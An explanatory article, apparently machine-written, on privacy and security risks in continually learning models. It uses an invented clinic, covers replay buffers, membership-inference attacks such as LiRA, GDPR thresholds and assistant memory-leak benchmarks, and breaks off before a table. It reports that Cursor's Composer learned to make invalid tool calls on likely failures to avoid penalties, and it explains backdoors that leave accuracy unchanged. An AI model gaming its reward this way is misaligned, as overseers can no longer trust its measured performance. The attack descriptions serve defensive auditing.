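# Measuring the privacy and security of what continually learning models retain

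## How models keep learning and where their knowledge is stored

Continual learning means training a model on data that arrives over time, while trying to keep what the model learned earlier. Much of machine learning assumes that a developer gathers a dataset, trains a model on it once and releases the result. A continually learning model instead goes through a series of updates, each of which produces a new version of the model. The updates may come from periodic retraining in a data centre or from training on a user's own device. Some AI assistants also save notes outside the model and read them back in later conversations.

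A continually learning model can expose information it has retained about the people whose data it learned from. It can also retain behaviour that somebody planted. Both risks can change with every update, so a test result for one version may not hold for the next.

A hypothetical clinic uses a model to sort patients' messages by urgency and subject. The clinic first trained the model on 100,000 messages. Every month it updates the model with 2,000 new messages, and it keeps 500 old ones for rehearsal so that the model does not lose what it learned from them. It sends every version to its partner clinics. After a year, the model has learned from 124,000 messages, and the partners hold 13 versions of it.

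### Systems that learn after release

Real systems can update their models much faster than the clinic does. The software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on its users' behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text and code) from interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into reward signals. Cursor uses these signals to adjust the whole model, then runs the new version through its evaluation suites and deploys it if they show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so a programmer may work with several versions in one day.

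OpenAI's ChatGPT learns about its users in another way, by drawing memories from ordinary conversation without being asked to remember something. OpenAI calls this process "dreaming". *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the company released a substantially improved version on June 4, 2026. The memories are text, and users can review and correct a summary of them.

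Keeping all the data and retraining from scratch each time is often infeasible when machines generate large amounts of sensor data. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch that covers 25 product configurations over five years. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives in the study, which included plain retraining on the new data. In a clinic, the obstacle to keeping old data is more likely to be legal or ethical, since the data consists of patients' messages.

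### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network stores what it learns in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. New training changes the same weights that support older skills, so performance on those skills can collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) trained a small network on 20 tasks in sequence, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through each task's data, average accuracy over all 20 tasks was 53%. With five passes per task it fell to 43%, because the network fitted each new task more closely at the expense of the earlier ones. When trained on shuffled data from all the tasks, the same network reached 83% with one pass and 89% with five, so it had enough capacity for all 20 tasks and the lower accuracy came from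 the order of the data.

Large language models also forget what they learned earlier. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which models' domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as developers fine-tuned them on one set of instructions after another. But a model that retains everything has trouble learning anything new. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2022) discusses this tension as the stability-plasticity dilemma.

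### Three families of methods, and what each one keeps

Surveys classify the remedies slightly differently, but nearly all include the same three families. For privacy and security, the important difference between these families is what each leaves on disk.

**Penalising changes to important weights.** The best-known method here is elastic weight consolidation. It adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

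$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_j$ is one weight, $\theta_j^*$ is its value after the earlier training, and $F_j$ estimates how much the earlier task depended on that weight. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight with a large $F_j$ away from $\theta_j^*$ adds a large penalty, while the other weights can change more freely during new training.

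The clinic could use this method without keeping any old messages, but it would have to keep two extra numbers for every weight, the old value and the importance. Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, made this extra storage visible by scoring methods on storage as well as accuracy. Elastic weight consolidation received a perfect score for saved examples, since it saves none, but only 0.4 out of 1 for model size. The importance values are averages over many records, so they reveal far less than the records themselves, but they are still statistics computed from people's data.

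A related technique, distillation, trains the new version to imitate the outputs of the old one. It needs no importance values, but the developer has to keep the old version until training ends.

**Replaying old data.** A replay buffer is a set of saved examples that the developer mixes into later training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, Gradient Episodic Memory, uses its buffer to check each training step. It computes the direction $g$ in which the new data would push the weights, and the direction $g_k$ that would reduce the loss on saved examples from each old task $k$. If the inner product $\langle g, g_k\rangle$ is negative for some old task, the step would probably reduce performance on that task, so the method replaces $g$ with the closest direction that avoids the conflict. On the rotated digits, the method raised average accuracy from 53% to 86% with one pass through the data.

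Larger buffers improved accuracy in an image recognition test, from 48.7% with 200 saved images to 65.4% with 5,120. Developers therefore have a reason to keep more old records, even though a privacy officer would want them to keep fewer. But small buffers can be enough. Hou and colleagues cite work on language models of up to 10 billion parameters in which a small share of old text and an adjusted learning rate kept losses on the original data close to negligible.

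Some developers replace the saved examples with synthetic ones from a generative model. Zheng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models*, note that this could protect privacy. Any protection depends on the generator, which learned from the original records and may reproduce parts of them.

The clinic uses ordinary replay. Its buffer holds 500 messages in patients' own words, and each monthly update trains the model on 2,500 messages, a fifth of them from the buffer. If a message stays in the buffer for a year, the model trains on it in 12 additional updates.

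**Adding or isolating parts of the network.** The third family gives new material its own weights. Some methods reserve part of the existing network for each task. Others freeze the network and attach small trainable modules. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common choice for language models, the developer freezes a large weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 8, then $W$ contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

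If the clinic trained a separate module each month on only that month's messages, everything the system learned from March's messages would be in one small file. The clinic could delete that file to remove March's influence, but a thief could also copy it and take what the system had learned.

### Written memory and the list of stores

The notes of an AI assistant do not fit into any of the three families, because the assistant can learn through them without changing its weights. Hou and colleagues treat this as part of a wider shift toward systems that accumulate abilities in memories, skill libraries and interaction rules outside the model.

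Written memory is easy for a person to read, but a product may store different kinds of it separately. ChatGPT keeps saved memories, which include details the user explicitly asked it to remember, separate from information it derives from past chats. When a user turns off the chat-history feature, OpenAI schedules the derived information for deletion within 30 days but keeps the saved memories. In business accounts, OpenAI says, memories belong to an individual account and are not shared with colleagues. The workspace owner can switch memory off, which deletes everyone's saved memories.

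Text can also travel from one place to another. If a user leaves a certain setting on, OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models, so that something that began as a note could end up influencing the weights. (The company also trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details such as health information unless the user asks.)

A store, then, is any place where a system keeps learned knowledge. There are five main kinds.

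| Store | What it physically holds | Who can typically read it | Who can typically alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbers shaped by all training so far | The developer and anyone who receives the file; others see only the outputs | Whoever runs the training, and indirectly anyone whose data enters it |
| Add-on modules | Small sets of extra weights, often for one task or dataset | The same people, though the files are easier to copy | Whoever trains, installs or swaps modules |
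| Replay buffer | Old examples, usually word for word | Staff and software with access to training storage | The same, and indirectly anyone whose data the system selects |
| Summary statistics | Importance values, averages and similar figures | Staff and software that run the training | The same |
| Written memory | Readable notes and past records | The user, the assistant, the provider and sometimes an administrator | The user and the assistant, and possibly the writer of any text the assistant reads |

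*Design Principles for Lifelong Learning AI Accelerators* (Kudithipudi, Daram and colleagues, 2023) recommends keeping a history of past model states so that engineers can diagnose a failure or return to an earlier version. These saved states may still contain information that the current version has lost.

### The accuracy matrix and backward transfer

The standard way to measure forgetting is to test the model on every task after each round of training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato arranged the results in a matrix $R$, in which $R(k,i)$ is the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $k$. Suppose the clinic's model first learns general message sorting, then messages about a vaccination campaign, then messages from a new patient app. The clinic and the figures are both invented.

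| | General sorting | Vaccination | Patient app |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| After task 2 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| After task 3 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The diagonal shows the accuracy on each task just after the model learned it. Down the first column, accuracy on general sorting falls from 0.92 to 0.80. The final average accuracy, which is the mean of the bottom row, is 0.86.

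Backward transfer compares the bottom row with the diagonal. For $T$ tasks it is

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\bigl(R(T,i)-R(i,i)\bigr)$$

For the clinic this gives

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{(0.80-0.92)+(0.87-0.90)}{2} = -0.075$$

The model lost an average of 7.5 percentage points on its earlier tasks. A positive value would mean that later training had improved performance on those tasks, as it did by five points for Gradient Episodic Memory on the rotated digits.

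Papers define this score differently, so readers should check the definition before comparing published figures. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues average the change after every task, not only after the last one, which changes the clinic's score to −0.07. Kudithipudi and colleagues write the two indices in the opposite order.

### Why accuracy carries no information about privacy or security

The clinic cannot tell from a falling or steady score whether its model has forgotten some old messages.

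$R$ is computed from test messages, which the model never trained on, whereas privacy concerns the training messages. Accuracy also counts only whether the top answer is right. Two models could label every test message identically, and so have the same matrix, even if one assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct label for messages it trained on and 0.80 for unfamiliar ones, while the other assigns 0.90 to both. Only the first model's confidence would reveal which messages it was trained on.

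A model can keep a skill without keeping a detectable trace of individual records. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) describes an image classifier that holds individual examples in a separate memory. In one test, the classifier still performed better than chance without access to that memory, while attempts to detect the images it was supposed to have forgotten were close to random guessing. The paper presents this as a stress test, not as normal use.

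Conversely, Hou and colleagues describe findings on "spurious forgetting", in which a language model's score drops although the underlying knowledge remains and is recoverable. Those findings concern general knowledge and may not hold for every personal record, but they show that a low score doesn't prove deletion. The clinic's model could fail at general sorting altogether, and the 500 messages would still be in the buffer. This is why *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, gives separate definitions of forgetting, one based on accuracy and another on whether an attacker can still detect the training record.

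### Privacy, security and the attacker's access

Privacy here means limiting what somebody can learn about people from the model or its stores, and security means limiting what an attacker can make the model do. If a partner clinic works out that a particular patient wrote about a pregnancy, that is a privacy failure. If an attacker gets the model to mark messages about chest pain as non-urgent, that is a security failure, even if no patient's information gets out.

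The basic privacy test is membership inference, which uses a model's response to a record to decide whether that record was in the training data. It works because models often respond differently to examples they trained on than to new ones, a difference that *P-MIA* (2025) attributes to overfitting. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance when everyone in the training data was a patient of a fertility clinic.

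Poisoning means altering training data or stored knowledge to harm or steer the model. In continual learning, each update gives an attacker a new opportunity to do this. Flaws in live data can also easily change a model's behaviour without an attacker, as happened with Cursor's Composer. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were then not penalised.

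A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Poisoning is one way to install it. Ordinary test messages do not contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can have the same accuracy matrix as a clean one.

The severity of these risks depends on what the attacker can access. The lowest level is access to only the latest version of the model, either through its answers or as a file. A new partner that received only the current model would have this level of access. After the first year, that model would reflect the combined influence of up to 124,000 messages.

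The next level is access to every version of the model, which the clinic's existing partners have. They can compare the model before and after the March update. Apart from randomness in training, any difference comes from the 2,500 messages used that month, which greatly narrows the search. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attacks comparing a model before and after data was removed outperformed standard membership inference on the original model alone. The clinic adds data rather than removing it, but the attacker still exploits a difference between two versions with a known cause.

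At the highest level, the attacker has direct access to the stores. An attacker who can open the replay buffer can read 500 patients' messages without having to infer them, and one who can write to it can insert examples that will go into the next update.

However, someone who can influence what a model learns may not be able to inspect it. A patient of the clinic may never see the model or any of its files, yet every message the patient sends could become training data next month.

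## Deciding what a model may retain and share

Suppose a test shows that a partner clinic can identify 3% of patients' messages as training data. Nobody can say whether 3% is acceptable until the clinic decides what partners may learn about its patients. The clinic also wants the model to retain some facts, such as that messages about chest pain are usually urgent.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out a widely used way of making this decision in a 2004 article, "Privacy as contextual integrity". Nissenbaum asks whether each flow of information from one party to another fits the norms of its setting, rather than sorting facts into private and public. Five things describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender passes it on, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty.

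*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented man with mild hypertension and an income of $72,000. An assistant writing to his doctor to arrange a check-up should mention the hypertension and leave out the income. In a message to his financial adviser, it should do the reverse.

A harder case arises when the recipient stays the same. A patient writes to the clinic about a miscarriage, and the clinic refers her to a gynaecologist at a partner clinic. The referral letter mentions the miscarriage, as she expects. A month later the gynaecologist receives the updated model, compares it with the previous version and works out that her message was in the training data. Both flows have the same sender, recipient, patient and type of information, but the terms differ. She agreed to a referral for treatment, not to the clinic distributing traces of her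 messages in software. The second flow is inappropriate even though the gynaecologist learned almost nothing new about her health.

### Writing retention rules

A retention rule turns a judgement like this into something staff can check. It states which information the clinic may keep, in which store, for how long, for what purpose and for whom.

The clinic first lists its stores: the weights of the current version, the earlier versions, the partners' copies and the replay buffer. It then lists the types of information in the messages, such as symptoms, names, phone numbers and remarks about relatives. It writes a rule for each type of information in each store, and gives every rule a test, a measure and a threshold the result must meet. Four of the clinic's rules might look like this, with invented thresholds.

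| Information and store | Retention rule | Test | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General links between wording and urgency, in the weights | Keep indefinitely, to sort messages at the clinic and its partners | Sort messages the model has not trained on | Average accuracy over all tasks | At least 0.85 |
| Whether a given message was in training, in the weights | Partners must not be able to find out | Membership inference using successive versions | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | At most 2% |
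| Names, phone numbers and patients' own wording, in the weights | Keep none | Plant 100 canaries and try to recover them | Canaries recovered | 0 |
| Whole messages, in the replay buffer | Keep for up to 12 months, for rehearsal, for training staff only; delete on request | Check dates, access logs and deletion requests every month | Breaches of the rule | 0 |

The accuracy rule is there because a model that retained nothing would pass all the other tests.

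To test for membership inference, the clinic could run an attack on 2,000 training messages and 2,000 messages it kept out of training. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack wrongly flags 20 of the unused messages as training messages. Random guessing at the same rate would correctly flag about 20 of the training messages, and the threshold allows 40.

Canaries are artificial records that the clinic places in the training data to see how many of them the model later reveals. Recovering none out of 100 is reassuring but doesn't prove the risk is zero. If the attack could recover 3% of such records, the clinic would still have about a 5% chance of recovering none of the 100.

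Rules about single items can also miss what several items reveal together. A user might give an assistant an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. A public directory might later show that the code refers to counselling at a particular clinic. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 288 synthetic cases of this kind and gave the assistant ordinary tasks that did not require the sensitive connection. With six memory systems, a small open model stated the full connection in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. When given the whole conversation history instead, it did so in 22.9%. The clinic should therefore test its stores as a whole, as well as item by item.

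### Thresholds that come from the law

If the clinic is in the European Union, it cannot choose all its thresholds freely. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous data, so the clinic needs to know whether its model counts as anonymous.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, set out when a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data directly from the model and the likelihood that somebody could obtain it through queries, deliberately or not, must both be insignificant for every person in the training data. A model is not anonymous merely because it consists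 of numbers. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The EDPB gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant". It lists attacks that developers could test, including membership inference and attempts to make a model repeat its training data, and warns that a good result is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. Since the standard applies to every person, a model with a low average risk could still fail because of one message in 100,000.

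The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July 2026 as a draft for public consultation, offer a more concrete test. The clinic can compare a model trained with a patient's records to one trained without them. An inference about the patient relies on those records if it works only with the first model, and comes from general patterns if it works equally well with both. The clinic's partners can already make a similar comparison because they hold every version of the model.

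Two other points in the draft affect the clinic's rules:

- **Confidence counts.** In one of the EDPB's examples, an attacker infers salaries from a dataset but gets only one employee's right with any confidence, and cannot tell which. The board does not count this as a successful attack. This is a reason to measure true positives at a low false positive rate, where an attacker can trust most of the accusations.
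- **Contracts are weak protection.** The clinic might want to rely on a contract that forbids its partners to attack the model. The board says that a contractual ban is not equivalent to a legal one and should only complement technical measures.

Opinion 28/2024 leaves some questions open for a clinic. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the Opinion doesn't address special categories of data, which include health data, or when a new purpose is compatible with the original one. Health data need an additional legal justification under the GDPR.

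Compatibility matters because the principle of purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Patients write to the clinic to get care, so training a model on their messages is a further use, and distributing that model is another. The EDPB expects developers to explain the purpose of each stage in some detail, including any plan to distribute the model. The clinic can check this by counting the messages in each store that lack a recorded purpose or legal basis, with a threshold of zero.

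The GDPR also gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances, for example when an organisation no longer needs their data for the original purpose. Deleting a message from the replay buffer is easy, but an erasure request may also cover the weights if they are not anonymous, and erasing the message from them is much harder. The clinic therefore needs a record of which updates used each message.

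### Benchmarks for assistants with memory

An assistant with written memory can draw on its notes whenever it writes something for the user, so it has to choose what to share. CIMemories tests those choices using ten invented people, each with an average of 147 facts and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating with a landlord. Labels mark facts as necessary or inappropriate to share for a given task. The model sees all the facts and writes a message to the recipient. A second model then checks which facts the message reveals.

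Mireshghallah and colleagues report two scores. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the messages include. The violation score is the share of facts that the model shared inappropriately at least once, over all the tasks and five attempts at each. This is a worst-case score, so it tends to rise with the number of attempts. If a model reveals a fact with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that it reveals the fact at least once in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For example, a 5% risk per attempt becomes a risk of about 23% over five attempts.

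Of the eight models in the study, GPT-4o had the lowest violation score, 14.8%, but it included only 44% of the necessary facts. Qwen-3 32B included 58% and had a violation score of 69.1%. GPT-5's violation score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. Models often picked the right subject but the wrong details. For example, GPT-5 gave a university's financial aid office most of the financial information it needed, along with some that it didn't. Telling the model to be more careful reduced violations but also made its messages leave out more of the necessary facts.

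Newer models have not all faced the same trade-off. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on a related failure, in which a memory from one part of a user's life inappropriately affects an answer about another. The median failure rate was 53%, but rates varied widely. GPT-5.2 failed on 4% of these cases, but did not make full use of helpful memories in 23% of the cases that called for them. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 18% of the first kind of case and 2% of the second. The questions were chosen to provoke failures, and a case counted as failed if any of three answers was bad, so these rates do not describe everyday conversations.

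Simple filters can prevent leaks by blocking so many memories that the assistant's memory becomes useless. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that let through only memories whose wording was close enough to the question. Its strictest setting cut average leakage from 50% to 0%, but raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested different memory systems with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The assistant wrote messages for 729 tasks in which only some stored facts were appropriate to share.

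| Memory system | Tasks with a leak | Helpful answers | Helpful and leak-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.7% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with a recall filter | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

HippoRAG 2 gave the most helpful answers and leaked the most. An assistant with no memory gave answers that were both helpful and leak-free more often than any of the five memory systems that had no filter. The recall filter is a language model that checks each retrieved memory and passes on sensitive ones only when the task clearly needs them. It lowered helpfulness by about five percentage points and nearly halved the share of tasks with a leak, but almost a third of tasks still had one.

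A good result may also not last. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which used *CIMemories* as one of its tests, found that harmless fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to judge what is appropriate to share. For instance, a model trained to be more helpful could bring up an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Screening text before a model learns it

A recall filter acts on information already in memory. Keeping sensitive text out would be safer, especially when it would otherwise be stored in the model's weights. Some researchers have tried to automate this by scoring how sensitive each piece of text is.

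Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What's Sensitive, Remember What Matters*, give every token $t$ a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Score}(t) = 1-\exp\bigl(-[\alpha S_1(t)+(1-\alpha)S_2(t)]\bigr)$$

$S_1$ is the negative logarithm of the probability $P$ that the model gave the token, so it is larger for less likely tokens. $S_2$ is larger for tokens that are common in a few tasks and rare in the rest. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The method then adds more noise to tokens with higher scores, a token-level form of differential privacy.

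If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $S_2$ is zero, the score is $1-\sqrt{P}$. A surname that the model gave a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.99, while a predictable word with a probability of 0.81 scores 0.1. After training on six tasks in sequence, the full method averaged 57% accuracy, compared with 43% for replay combined with a standard method that treats sensitive and ordinary words alike.

However, surprise is not a reliable sign of sensitivity. "I am pregnant" is sensitive but contains only common words, while a spelling mistake is surprising but usually harmless. The score also doesn't depend on the recipient or the terms of the flow, so the patient's miscarriage would score the same in the referral and in the leak. If a surname stays in the clinic's replay buffer for a year, the model may learn to predict it through repetition, and the surname's score would fall just as the model was memorising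 it.

Another approach is to give the filter the retention rule. In a separate test, Goel and colleagues had a language model read a policy such as "Do not retain the user's health information" and drop any entry that broke it. They used 96 facts and 12 policies. Each fact was forbidden under one policy and allowed under the other 11, so a filter that only avoided sensitive-sounding subjects would do badly. Without the filter, the memory system could return up to 100% of the forbidden facts. The filter reduced this to at most 15.6%, but the system also lost 15.5% of the permitted facts.

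Suppose the clinic used a filter with the same error rates, and 200 of its 2,000 monthly messages contained forbidden information. The filter would miss about 31 of those 200 and wrongly block about 280 of the 1,800 messages the clinic was allowed to use.

### When people disagree about the norms

People disagree about which information flows are appropriate. One patient may not mind if the staff of every partner clinic know about their diabetes, while another may not want even the receptionist to know. If a benchmark has one correct answer for each flow, a model's score may only measure how closely its answers match the designers' opinions.

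Researchers can respond to this disagreement by measuring it. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 label each combination of fact and task from three points of view, based on Alan Westin's surveys of attitudes to privacy: someone who guards privacy strictly, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned about it. They collected ten labels for each point of view and scored only the combinations for which all 30 labels were the same. An average task had 6.7 necessary facts and 83.7 inappropriate ones, which leaves about 56 of the 147 facts, or 38%, without a label. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the published dataset for its many missing labels, but some are probably missing because Mireshghallah and colleagues deliberately excluded combinations without full agreement.

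The violation scores cover only clear cases, which makes them easier to defend, but they don't measure how models handle contested ones. Three characters played by one model are also a poor substitute for a survey, because their agreement may reflect the model more than what people think.

The clinic could ask its patients instead. If a proportion $p$ of them consider a flow appropriate, the entropy of their answers measures how divided they are:

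$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H$ is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when opinion is evenly split. If one patient in 20 approves of a flow, $H$ is 0.29, and the clinic could reasonably forbid it for everyone. If nine in 20 approve, $H$ is 0.99, and a single rule would go against the wishes of nearly half the patients. But $H$ is also 0.29 when 19 patients approve and one objects, and that patient may have the most to lose.

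Where opinion is divided, the clinic can let each patient decide. Goel and colleagues take this approach to written memory, letting a user's own policy override the default norms. Individual choices are harder to respect when information is stored in a model's weights, because everyone's messages shape the same weights. If a patient objects, the safest option is to leave that patient's messages out of the training data and the replay buffer.

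## Testing whether a record can be detected from successive versions

To check its retention rule on membership inference, the clinic has to attack its own model, using messages whose status it already knows.

A simple attack flags a message as training data if the model has a low loss on it, meaning that the model gave the correct label a high probability. But an easy message, such as a request to renew a prescription, may have an equally low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while a rambling message about three different complaints may have a low loss only because the model trained on it. A good attack therefore has to allow for how difficult each message is.

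### The likelihood-ratio attack

The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, does this with reference models, which the tester trains in the same way as the target model. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, treat it as the strongest known attack. The clinic would carry it out as follows:

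1. Gather a pool of messages, half from the training data and half that the clinic kept out of training.
2. Train 64 reference models, each on a random half of the pool. For any one message, about 32 of the models have trained on it and 32 have not.
3. Give the message to every reference model, note the probability $p$ of the correct label, and convert it to a score, $\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This spreads out probabilities close to 1, which would otherwise be hard to tell apart.
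4. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on the message and another to the scores from models that did not.
5. Give the message to the target model and work out which distribution fits its score better.
6. Repeat this for every message, then set a threshold that only a chosen share of the unused messages exceed.

Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, write the comparison in step 5 as a likelihood ratio:

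$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(\phi_{\text{target}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}))}{\Pr(\phi_{\text{target}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}))}$$

Suppose the target model gives the correct label of the rambling message a probability of 0.98, which is a score of 3.9. Reference models that trained on the message have a mean score of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Reference models that didn't train on it have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The ratio, which is how many times as likely the score is if the message was in training, is then about 12. The prescription request might also get a probability of 0.98, but if both groups of reference models score around 3.9 on it, the ratio is close to 1 and the score gives almost no evidence of whether the request was in training.

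### Why the false positive rate has to be low

Suppose an attack flags 2% of training messages and 0.1% of unused ones. In a test on 1,000 of each, it flags 20 training messages and one unused message, so about 95% of the messages it flags were used in training. Its accuracy is only 51%, barely better than chance. An attack that flags 51% of training messages and 49% of unused ones has the same accuracy, but only 51% of the messages it flags were used in training. Only the first attack lets a partner identify some patients' messages with confidence. Because average accuracy doesn't show this difference, researchers now report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

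The figure of 95% assumes that half of the candidates were in the training data. If a partner instead ran the attack on 100,000 messages, 1% of which were in the training data, it would correctly flag 20 of the 1,000 training messages and wrongly flag 99 of the other 99,000. Only about 17% of the flagged messages would then be training messages. A partner that tests only patients it knows to have written to the clinic would get a figure closer to 95%, and one that tests every document it holds would get a figure closer to 17%.

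Measuring a very low false positive rate takes many unused messages. At a rate of 0.1%, testing 1,000 of them would produce one false alarm on average, but could easily produce none or three by chance. If the clinic tested 10,000 and saw 10 false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100 false alarms among 100,000, the range would be about 0.08% to 0.12%. The clinic therefore needs at least 10,000 unused messages for a useful estimate of a 0.1% rate. It has set aside 2,000, so it is better off measuring at 1%, as its retention rule specifies.

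The true positive rate is uncertain too. If the attack finds 40 of 2,000 training messages, the estimate is 2%, but the plausible range is about 1.4% to 2.7%. A result at the clinic's threshold therefore does not show that the true rate is below it.

### Why two versions reveal more than one

If the average of 100 values is 50.0, their sum is 5,000. If adding one value raises the average to 50.4, the new sum is 5,090.4. Anyone who has both averages can therefore calculate that the added value is 90.4, which they couldn't do from either average alone.

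When an update adds many values, an attacker can still subtract the old total from the new one and recover the average of the new batch. A record $z$ shifts the average of a batch of $n$ values by $(z-\mu)/n$, where $\mu$ is the usual mean. The batch average also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing the shift by this noise gives the strength of the signal:

$$\frac{|z-\mu|}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

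In the clinic's case, an attacker who sees both averages has to detect a record among a batch of 2,000 values, while one who sees only the latest average has to detect it among all 124,000. The first attacker's signal is about eight times stronger, since $\sqrt{124{,}000/2{,}000}\approx 7.9$.

Even then, a single average reveals little about one record among 2,000. But a trained model contains far more than one number, and the signal grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ when there are $d$ independent measurements of each record. In *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022) note that accurate inference from one average requires $d$ to be much larger than the number of records in the whole dataset, whereas with averages from before and after an update, $d$ only has to be much larger than the number of records in the update.

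*Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) proves that, for running averages of normally distributed data, all the evidence lies in the releases immediately before and after the update that might contain the record, provided the attacker knows which update that is. The strength of the best attack then depends on the batch size and on how unusual the record is, but not on when the record arrived or how many versions followed. An attack that uses only the final release gets weaker as data accumulates.

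Michel and colleagues used the same principle to build attacks on neural networks. One attack checks whether the weights changed between two versions in the direction that training on the record would have pushed them. In tests on a simple image classifier, it revealed more than attacks that used only the loss on the same two versions. The clinic's partners have the files, so they could use this stronger attack.

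By the same reasoning, the clinic could reduce the risk by releasing versions less often. Releasing one every three months would mix each message with about 6,000 others and, if the model behaved like an average, weaken the signal by a factor of 1.7.

### Experiments on updated models

Jagielski and colleagues tested how much an earlier version of a model helps an attacker detect a record. They trained a model, updated it with new examples and let an attacker query both versions without seeing their weights. They then showed the attacker one example. Half of the time it came from the update, and otherwise it was an unused example from the same source. The attacker had to decide from the models' outputs whether the example was in the update.

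The attack computes a score for the example on the old version, $\ell(x;f_0)$, and on the new one, $\ell(x;f_1)$. It then combines them by taking either the difference or the ratio:

$$\ell(x;f_1)-\ell(x;f_0) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\ell(x;f_1)+c}{\ell(x;f_0)+c}$$

The small constant $c$ prevents division by numbers close to zero. The score can be the ordinary loss or the output of LiRA.

The ratio and the difference are both useful because the effect of training depends on the loss. Suppose a model is a single point, and training moves it toward a new example by one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$. If the loss is the squared distance to the example, the step multiplies it by exactly $(1-2\eta)^2$, so the ratio identifies the example perfectly. If the loss is the plain distance, the step reduces it by $\eta$, so the difference identifies the example perfectly. Real networks follow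 neither rule exactly, and neither formula was best in every experiment.

An attacker needs detailed scores to benefit from comparing versions. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, an attacker who learns only whether each version's answer is right or wrong detects records no more accurately with the old version than without it.

The experiments used four datasets: FMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), Purchase100 (shopping histories) and IMDb (film reviews). The models ranged from logistic regression on FMNIST to the language model BERT on IMDb. The experiments also compared updates that trained on only the new examples with updates that trained on all the data so far. The table shows attack accuracy for the smallest updates, which were 10 examples for FMNIST and IMDb and 250 for the other two. Each cell gives the better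 baseline using only the latest version, then the best result using both versions, with the ordinary loss as the score.

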